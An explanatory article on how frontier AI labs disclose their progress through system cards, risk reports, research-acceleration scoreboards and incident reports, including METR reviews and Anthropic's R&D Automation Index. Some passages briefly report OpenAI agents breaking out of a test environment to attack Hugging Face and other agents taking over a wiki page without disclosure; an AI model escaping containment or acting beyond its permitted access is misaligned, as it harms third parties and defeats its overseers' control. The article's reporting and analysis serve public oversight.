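# What AI labs disclose about their own progress: transparency reports, scoreboards and incident reports

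## What do AI labs publish about their own progress and failures?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier labs publish a good deal about their own work, including what a new model can do and what harm it might cause, how much of the company's research AI now carries out, and cases in which a model or a safeguard failed. Governments, journalists and independent researchers depend on this material because they have few other ways of learning how fast AI advances inside the companies. The labs decide most of what goes into it, and they usually know the facts months before anyone else.

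### Why outsiders depend on the labs

Once a lab has released a model, anyone can test it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates how long a task each model can complete. But the strongest model is often one that the public cannot yet use. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, lists among its main findings that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model. By the company's own account, cited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), staff used the model widely during the later stages of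 its development.

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. Several earlier authors restricted the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged" work inside the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the infrastructure on which the lab trains its models, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition is more useful for judging research speed, because a lab keeps using a model for research after it goes on sale.

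When a public product goes wrong, users notice and the company often fixes it. Internal deployment lacks that check. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public release, because what a lab does with its best model today determines which products exist later, and when. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what a lab should disclose about it.

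Tests of released models also don't show how fast research is moving. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that draws on the company's own records, Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires records of, for example, how many experiments researchers run, how often they have to take over from an AI model halfway through a task, or how the company divides its computing power between projects. Only the labs have such records, and they have reasons to keep them private. Disclosing a sudden shift in computing power, for instance, could alert a competitor to a new training run well before release.

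Even an invited reviewer may be unable to publish the evidence it sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to non-public data and left it free to publish its highest-level conclusions. Before publication, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Specialists in the governance of internal deployment also lack information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, acknowledges a significant gap in what is known about how labs organise it.

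### Transparency reports, scoreboards and incident reports

In a transparency report, an AI lab describes the capabilities, risks and safeguards of a model or of the company as a whole. The two main kinds are system cards, which labs publish when they release a model, and risk reports, which they publish periodically to cover the risks from all their models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence for the section on automated research, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used its models.

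A scoreboard is a set of figures that a lab publishes to show its progress over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, reports among its figures that the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The unit is easy to mistake for a measure of output. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in *Fortune*, describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day. OpenAI had counted running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed repair still adds a full workday to the total.

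An incident report describes a particular failure, including when and why it happened and what the lab changed afterwards. OpenAI published one in August 2026 about an incident the month before, in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| | Transparency report | Scoreboard | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for publication | Release of a model (system card) or a date in the calendar (risk report) | The lab's own decision | A failure that the lab or someone outside it has discovered |
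| Author | The lab | The lab | The lab, sometimes alongside outside investigators |
| Main readers | Regulators, safety researchers, business customers | Policymakers and the general public | Affected parties, security specialists, regulators |
| Unit | A model, or all of the lab's models together | A trend | An event |
| Frequency | System cards with major releases; Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026 | OpenAI in September and November 2026; Anthropic in September 2026, with more planned | Irregular |
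| Outside checks | Evaluators such as METR, for some models and some sections | METR assessed research acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026; Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators | Victims, journalists, and investigators whom the lab admits |
| Typical omissions | Internal test suites and survey data; details of how the lab itself uses the model | Raw records; absolute amounts of computing power | Incidents that the lab never reported |

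The categories in the table overlap in practice. For example, OpenAI's September scoreboard also includes incident reporting, in a chart of how computing power for one kind of training fell after 20 July, when the company temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure in response to the attack.

Outside checks are uneven and can be unfavorable to the lab. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions too coarse. A reader without METR's access would have had trouble judging how strong the survey's evidence was. Incidents pose a more basic problem, because there may be no report for outsiders to review. Kahn mentions evidence, which surfaced in early September 2026, that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on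 a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

### From model cards to scoreboards

The earliest forerunner of these documents is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented at a conference in early 2019. They wanted developers to attach a short, standard record to each model so that buyers and regulators could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. Each card was to be a page or two long, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) recounts. The two worked examples were for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the template's nine headings, which include intended use, training data and ethical considerations. None of them covered the developer's own use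 of the model in building the next one. There was little reason to ask about that in 2019, since a smile detector does not help anyone build a better one.

System cards applied the idea to much more general models. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. It ran to dozens of pages, and much of it dealt with dangerous uses that testers had tried before release. Later that year Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These policies introduced thresholds, which are capability levels set in advance that trigger stronger safeguards or a warning. In a system card, a lab now had to report which thresholds the model had reached as well as describe the model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, was the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity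 under its framework.

Regular figures on AI's part in AI research were the last kind of disclosure to appear. Anthropic's June essay contained previously unreported internal data, but it was a one-off publication. OpenAI published its first scoreboard on 6 September 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research AI performs (including an index on which its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work), how well humans and monitoring systems oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The stated aim was to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic intends to keep publishing the measurements, according to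 Raj's *AI is now building AI*. OpenAI issued a second *Research acceleration* report in November. Regular scoreboards are therefore only a few months old, and outsiders have had little time to learn which of their figures are reliable.

### Recursive self-improvement and time horizon

Most of the new figures relate to concerns about recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. In a lab, this would roughly mean that agents write code and run experiments for the next model, researchers finish that model sooner, and the new model takes over harder parts of the work on its successor. If each cycle is faster than the last, progress could outpace people's ability to supervise it.

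The labs use the term for different points on this path. Anthropic reserves it for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". In its November report, OpenAI defines RSI as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and uses "full RSI" for something further along. A lab whose agents speed up research even slightly is therefore already engaged in RSI by OpenAI's definition but has not yet reached it by Anthropic's.

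Time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of problems. One problem, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors, which took people about eight hours. METR then gives such problems to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and around three hours for GPT-5 (2025).

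The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a human. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours may finish a three-hour task in a few minutes, and it will fail about half of the tasks of that length. Anthropic's essay obscures this by describing Mythos Preview as able to "work for" at least 16 hours, which sounds like how long the model can keep running. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the two are not comparable.

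### Level, rate and acceleration

A level is how much AI does at a given moment, such as the share of a lab's code that it writes. A rate is how fast models improve, for instance in ECI points per year. Acceleration is the present rate divided by an earlier rate, so 2x means twice as fast. News coverage tends to conflate the three, even though any of them can change while the others stay the same.

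At an imaginary lab, agents do 20% of research tasks in January and 60% in December, while the lab's best model gains 15 ECI points a year throughout. The agents' share of tasks has tripled, but the acceleration is 1x, meaning that progress has not sped up. If the agents' share instead stayed at 20%, but the lab bought much more computing power and its models began to gain 30 points a year, the acceleration would be 2x because of the computing power, not the agents.

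Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Agents probably didn't cause the change, since by Anthropic's count Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase until February 2025.

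By May 2026 that share had passed 80%. Yet Epoch AI puts the growth of the best ECI score since late 2024 at just 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November figures. OpenAI gives 16.4 points a year for the frontier models it has tracked since August 2025. The second rate is about 1.2 times the first, but this ratio doesn't properly measure acceleration, because OpenAI used its own version of the index and the two periods overlap. The comparison with Anthropic's code share is also imprecise, because the share comes from one company and the index from the whole industry, and faster research may take months to show up in a finished model. Still, the very large rise in the code share has so far coincided with at most a modest rise in the index's growth rate.

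Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six spent writing code and four spent waiting for computing power and deciding what to try. If agents make the coding four times as fast, it takes one and a half weeks instead of six, and the whole project takes five and a half. The project moves only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI likewise says of its own scoreboard that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort, and that overall progress will probably lag behind the published metrics.

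Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much AI would have to raise researchers' productivity to double the overall pace of progress. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, is very sceptical of that estimate and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If the fourfold gain were real, a doubling of progress would be close by Redwood's estimate but a long way off by Anthropic's.

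## What do system cards say about the speed of AI research, and what do they omit?

Anthropic's system cards also formally consider a doubling of the pace of AI progress, the point over which Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree. With each new model, Anthropic has to decide whether AI now speeds up its research enough for the model to reach a threshold in its safety policy. It decided that each model from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Claude Haiku 5.5 in October had not reached the threshold. The cards explain part of the reasoning, but Anthropic has kept much of the most important evidence private.

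### How the labs define the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, restates the threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained 2x acceleration in its own progress that it can attribute to AI.

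The threshold's qualifiers matter as much as its number. One unusually good model is not a sustained acceleration. A lab also would not cross the threshold if it doubled its pace by buying more computing power or because its researchers had a run of good ideas. Anthropic therefore has to measure an acceleration and judge what caused it, and the second task is much harder.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model rates "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, shown by either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in OpenAI's models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The faster pace would have to last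 for several months. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, refers to progress substantially faster than historical rates but gives no figure.

A lab can meet one of these definitions and not another. If AI tripled the speed of research, the lab would be well past Anthropic's yardstick but short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Whether it had reached High would depend on how useful a mid-career engineer is to a researcher, which OpenAI does not express as a rate. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays doesn't show whether a lab has reached these levels, because it measures only how long the agents run.

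### How Anthropic reaches a finding

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model, copies saved at different points in training. It bases its decision on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. For Opus 5, the company ran the tests of AI research ability on an earlier snapshot that it considered representative of the final model.

The tests were originally meant to rule out danger, since a model that failed at short, well-defined research tasks presumably could not speed up research as a whole. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human effort, and Opus 5 achieved 449-fold. In another task, the model writes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) for an unfamiliar language. Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the complex tests, below the 90% that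 Anthropic equates with 40 hours of work.

Opus 5 beat the highest human mark on all but two tasks in the suite. Anthropic concedes that the suite therefore no longer provides evidence that the model is below the threshold, and it now publishes the results only for comparison with earlier models. Those comparisons also need care. On a forecasting task where lower error is better, Opus 5 scored 5.68 and missed the mark of 5.3, which the older Opus 4.7 had met with 4.78.

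With the tests exhausted, Anthropic relied most on its employees' experience. Staff had used Opus 5 extensively at work before its release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic also looked at its capability trend and at internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use the model and how much they produce. From these it concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, mainly in engineering rather than in research judgement, but had not doubled the pace of progress.

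Daily use is relevant evidence, since Anthropic's researchers know what their jobs involve and a benchmark covers only a small part of them. But it is better evidence of whether a model can replace researchers than of how much it speeds up research, because a lab could double its pace with models that still need a senior researcher to direct them. Anthropic also publishes each system card on the day it releases the model, so the card can contain more information about the effects of earlier models than about those of the new one.

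By September Anthropic had added a more concrete test, built from engineering problems that its staff had solved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, according to the company's transparency hub, a website that summarizes its system cards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic believes a model that could substitute for its research staff would reach 85%. The test improves on a general impression of usefulness, but outsiders cannot inspect the problems or tell why the mark is 85%.

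Each company makes the final decision itself. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made it together. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership. Outside testers contribute to both companies' system cards, but neither company needs their approval for its finding.

In February, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, was already uneasy about this process. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he supported that model's release but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's and said that it gave readers relatively little information about what was going on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) opens by describing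 the company's checks before release, which included targeted attempts to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI has published its most detailed figures on the speed of its research in its scoreboards instead.

### The same finding from April to October 2026

Anthropic measures the trend with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls AECI. In the Mythos Preview card, as quoted in a forum post by andsoitis, the company reported that the trend had bent upwards, by an amount that varied significantly with the choice of data and method. It attributed the bend to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models of the time. By the company's account, the acceleration therefore did not count towards the threshold.

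Opus 4.7 and 4.8 then returned to the old trend line. Opus 5 was the first model of its class to score above the line, with 162.1 points. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 158.0 to 167.3, so Anthropic could not distinguish it from Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. The company saw no sign of further acceleration, though it called the picture "not conclusive". It also argued that staff would have used the model more heavily than they had if its research ability had improved greatly in practice.

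Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 in September, seven points higher than Opus 5 two months earlier. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic had put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year, a rate at which a seven-point gain would take about six months. The comparison is rough because Anthropic recalculates every score whenever it adds models, and the margins of error are wide. Anthropic still concluded that it had not observed a sustained doubling attributable to AI and that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers.

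In a post about METR's October assessment, Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the autumn system card for Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration estimate of "at least a 1.5x speedup" and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. Anthropic's summaries of the two cards contain neither figure. Mowshowitz doesn't explain whether the 1.5x is a ratio of two trend lines or a broader judgement about research speed, so the two figures may not be comparable.

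The higher figure has little to do with Haiku itself. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October as a cheap model for high-volume work such as summaries and classification, and still recommended its larger models for complex programming, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Haiku 5.5」発表 API料金最大90％減、性能も向上* (2026). In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had calculated the ratio from frontier models only. If it did so again in October, the 1.7x describes its strongest models at the time, even though the figure appeared in Haiku's card.

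| Model (2026) | AECI score | Main grounds for the finding | Acceleration, according to Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 162.1 | No sustained doubling due to AI; not close to replacing researchers | None given |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | 169.12 | The same, with 55.8% on the internal engineering test | At least 1.5x |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 167.93 | Similar to or less capable than Opus 5.5 | None given |
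| Claude Haiku 5.5, October | "Well below" Opus 5.5 | Much less capable than Opus 5.5 | About 1.7x |

Neither estimate contradicts Anthropic's finding, since both are below 2x and neither separates AI's contribution from other causes. But the finding is only a yes or no, so someone who read only the conclusions would have seen no change between July and October, even if the company was getting closer to its own threshold.

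Several of the findings also depend on one another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, Anthropic noted that the model did not advance the frontier set by its more capable models. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 similarly, by comparing them with Opus 5.5. This is sensible for a weaker model and saves a good deal of testing, but if Anthropic was wrong about Opus 5.5, the findings for the two smaller models lose their support.

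### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees how much AI helps them. For the Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025, it surveyed 18 people, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. The median respondent reported working about twice as fast, and the average was more than three times as fast. In a larger survey in March 2026, the median was about four times as fast. Heavy users don't represent the whole staff well, because people who benefit most from a tool tend to use it most. Respondents also have to guess how much they would have done in the same weeks without AI.

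METR tested how well programmers make that comparison in a randomised trial published in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

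The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Before they started, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The 19% slowdown can't be applied to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Most participants also had less than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and the one developer with more was 38% faster with AI. The gap between the felt and the measured effect is still relevant. People may have become better judges since then, because they have had more practice and the tools now complete whole tasks. But employees of an AI company may be inclined to overrate their own product.

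METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The follow-up removed most of the grounds for claiming that AI slows experienced programmers down, but it did not make self-reports more reliable. Replacing surveys with trials also gets harder as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

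A lab can run such trials on its own staff more easily than METR can, because it can assign the work. It could also check survey answers against its logs. Anthropic's internal measures combine productivity estimates with records of use and output, but the Opus 5 card does not show how much weight each received.

### What the cards leave out

The most consequential gap is the lab's unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7x in the Haiku card to about 1.9x once METR could include the company's recent internal models. METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5x to 2.8x, which includes 2x. If a threshold is set at 2x, leaving out the newest models could change whether the lab appears to have crossed it, although the cause of the acceleration would still be in question.

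The evidence behind the internal measures is also missing. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it publishes "limited amounts on these internal measures for competitive reasons" and refers readers to its June essay on recursive self-improvement. For its review of the February risk report, METR received an unpublished supplement with some results of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration, but ordinary readers get only Anthropic's interpretation of such records.

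This makes it hard to look for evidence against a finding. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing inconvenient results, including the failure of its old test suite and Opus 5's above-trend score. But it reports in the July card that acceleration fell "short of" a doubling and doesn't estimate how far short. The same statement would be true of a lab at 1.1x and a lab at 1.9x, even though their positions would be very different.

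Training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model, is also missing. In the section on how it trained Opus 5, Anthropic describes its data sources, its web crawler and the model's knowledge cutoff of May 2026. On the transparency hub, it names its three cloud providers and the software it used. Because neither account gives a figure for compute, an outsider cannot tell whether a model scored higher because Anthropic used more compute to train it or because the company found better methods, perhaps with the help of AI. The threshold covers only acceleration due to AI, so readers cannot check the attribution on which the finding depends.

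Thresholds can also change while the conclusion stays the same. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By July 2026, the standard for replacement had become the company's entire research staff. The newer wording has advantages, because it is closer to the outcome that worries people and the acceleration test can catch a model that replaces nobody. But a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would have crossed the old threshold and might not cross the new one. Readers who see "does not cross the threshold" in cards from different years therefore need to check whether the threshold is the same.

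Smaller edits can matter as well. In a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic records that it changed the description of an earlier commitment to report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The phrase "all future models" that exceed Opus 4.5's capabilities became "all future frontier models". Anthropic presented the edit as a correction to match its original promise, though the added word leaves more room to exempt a model that is strong but not the company's strongest. After the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also rewrote its account of the safeguards on using that model to develop frontier language models, because the safeguards themselves had changed. Since cards can change after publication, a quotation from one should carry a date.

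System cards may give less detail where a lab already has safeguards in place. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that a model's exact position then matters less, and that it may discuss the question more briefly. This approach is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but it is less helpful to readers who want to know how fast AI is advancing.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, two major releases came without a card. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in late March. Google published the model card about three weeks later and said the first release had been experimental. Until then, the public was using the model without Google's account of its risks.

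xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July without any safety information. In Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the newsletter reported that outside testers had since obtained detailed instructions from the model for making two nerve agents, tabun and VX. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but their criticism was about a practice that their own companies followed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had in fact tested for dangerous capabilities. If so, the results existed and xAI had simply not published them.

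xAI issued a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. Both labs were more punctual by November 2025, when Google published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework with Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI released Grok 4.1 together with a card.

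## What does it mean that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic reports in its system cards whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. On 17 September 2026, the company published a different measure, the share of its research that AI carries out. According to its prototype R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. This means that for about a quarter of the work in the index, Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. It does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the research programme, or that research is a quarter faster.

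### How Anthropic arrives at a share

Anthropic starts from records of its own work. These include messages on Slack, the company's chat platform, and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic's own models then rate how much of each piece of work AI did, on a scale from AL0 (none) to AL5 (all of it, without a human). The last step is a division:

share led by AI = weight of the items rated AL4 or above ÷ weight of all rated items

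The meaning of "26% of the work" depends on how the items are weighted. It is a share of items if they all count equally, and a share of hours if each is weighted by the time it takes.

Suppose AI leads 26 of the 100 items a lab completes. If each of those takes one hour and each of the other 74 takes five, AI leads 26% of the items but only 6.6% of the hours (26 of 396). If the AI-led items took five hours each and the others took one, AI would lead 64% of the hours. The share also depends on how hours are measured, because an agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day. If the lab counted actual running time, AI's share would fall as agents got faster.

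The choice of records can also bias the result. A senior researcher might spend an afternoon deciding between two training methods and write one short message about it, while an agent that runs forty tests leaves a long written record. An index built from documents may therefore give too little weight to human judgement, the part of research that Anthropic says AI has sped up least.

### Epoch AI's scale

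The six levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks each involves. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI could affect, but it describes computer research very broadly. One listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

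Epoch AI made a more detailed list for frontier labs, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for instance, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping the finished product available to users. The team split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It then rated how much it thought current AI automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5.

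The table paraphrases the scale and applies it to an invented case, in which a training run starts to go wrong.

| Level | What AI does | The failing training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer finds and repairs the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional look-ups, ideas or polishing | The engineer asks a model what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; the human drives and reviews everything | A model drafts a script for searching the logs, and the engineer does the rest |
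| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks under close human direction | The engineer tells an agent which logs to search and which settings to test, then works out the cause from the results |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request; the human supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks why the run is failing, and an agent searches the logs, tests possible causes and prepares a repair for approval |
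| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

AL3 and AL4 differ mainly in who breaks the problem into steps. At AL4, a person can still choose the problem, and usually does. This is a weaker sense of "lead" than the ordinary one, since a scientist who leads a project normally decides what it is about. Wheatley describes the move to "AI leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. Claude could reach AL4 on tasks that involve such decisions, but a routine repair also qualifies.

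Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that others develop better ways to make them. It rated types of task based on its general impression of what AI can do. Anthropic improved on this by applying the scale to records of work that people and agents had done, but a person or model still has to judge whether the human direction in each case was "close".

### From under 1% to 26% in six months

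In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. By subtraction, at least 64% of the work was at AL3, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of theirs. The 90% figure already includes the 26%.

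The share of research that AI leads can rise from almost nothing to a quarter after a fairly small change in what agents do, because a task counts only once it passes a threshold. Suppose a task counts as AI-led when an agent does at least 80% of it without direction. If agents go from doing 75% of the work to 85% on 25 of a lab's 100 tasks, the AI-led share rises from zero to 25%.

The same two figures also support very different forecasts. A straight line through the February and August figures rises about four points a month and reaches 100% in early 2028. An exponential curve through them reaches 100% in November 2026. Neither forecast is very reliable, because the work that Claude does not yet lead probably includes the work that is hardest to hand over.

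Still, the rise is hard to dismiss. Benchmarks measure what a model can do with well-prepared problems. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. In its June essay, Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Real research problems rarely come so well prepared. If the index is even roughly right, Anthropic's staff now give Claude whole tasks that they were still directing step by step in the winter.

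### When a model does the rating

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Small rating errors can shift the index by several points. Suppose AI leads 20 of 100 items, and the rater misses 5% of those (one item) and wrongly counts 10% of the other 80 (eight items) as AI-led. The index would be 27%, seven points too high, even though the rater classified 91 of the 100 items correctly. The errors don't cancel out because the rater can wrongly count four times as many items as it can miss.

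The February figure limits how much of the result this can explain. The same careless rater would have reported 10% in February even if AI had led none of the work, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. If the company rated both months the same way, its rater can't have wrongly counted more than about 1% of items as AI-led in February. At that error rate, the August figure would be almost exactly right.

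But the error rate may have changed. A rater can easily tell AL4 from AL1 but has much more trouble telling it from AL3, and at least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August. Agents also write some of the records. If an agent writes that it found and fixed a bug, and the engineer who pointed it to the right file left no note, a rater would probably conclude that the agent led. Anthropic could test for this by asking staff to rate a random sample of their own tasks without seeing the model's ratings, and publishing how often the two sets of ratings matched at each level. The staff ratings would be imperfect too, since programmers in METR's trial judged their own speed badly, but it is easier to remember who directed a task than to estimate how long it would have taken without AI.

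### Why the index does not measure speed

An item counts as AI-led however long the agent took, even if a person would have finished it sooner, so the 26% figure doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. METR tried to estimate that speed-up in its October assessment, and reports that much of the private evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

A share can also rise because the lab takes on different work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason, since having AI changes what a company does. Suppose AI leads 10 of a lab's 100 tasks. Because agents are cheap, the lab adds 20 small AI-led checks that it wouldn't have bothered with before. AI now leads 30 of 120 tasks, or 25%, but it hasn't taken over any existing work, and the lab has gained only the value of the extra checks.

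The extra checks may catch faults that would have ruined an experiment, so being able to run them gives a lab some advantage.

Another problem is that tasks of very different importance may each count as one item. The decision to scale up a new training method can commit weeks of computing power, while a repair to a plotting script commits none. Epoch AI says its own list has a related problem, because nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. Some human tasks may disappear. Researchers write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, for example, but agents might share results in another way. An index based on human tasks would then miss part of the change.

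The index also depends on how a lab chooses to use its models. If Anthropic required staff to approve every step of an agent's work, many tasks would drop from AL4 to AL3 even though the same model was doing them. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if labs agree to slow development.

### Shares of code have the same gap

Before the index existed, labs published simpler measures, such as the share of code written by AI. Anthropic reported more than 80% of merged code, and Google reported 75% of new code. These figures don't measure speed, and they aren't directly comparable because "merged" and "new" can describe different sets of code.

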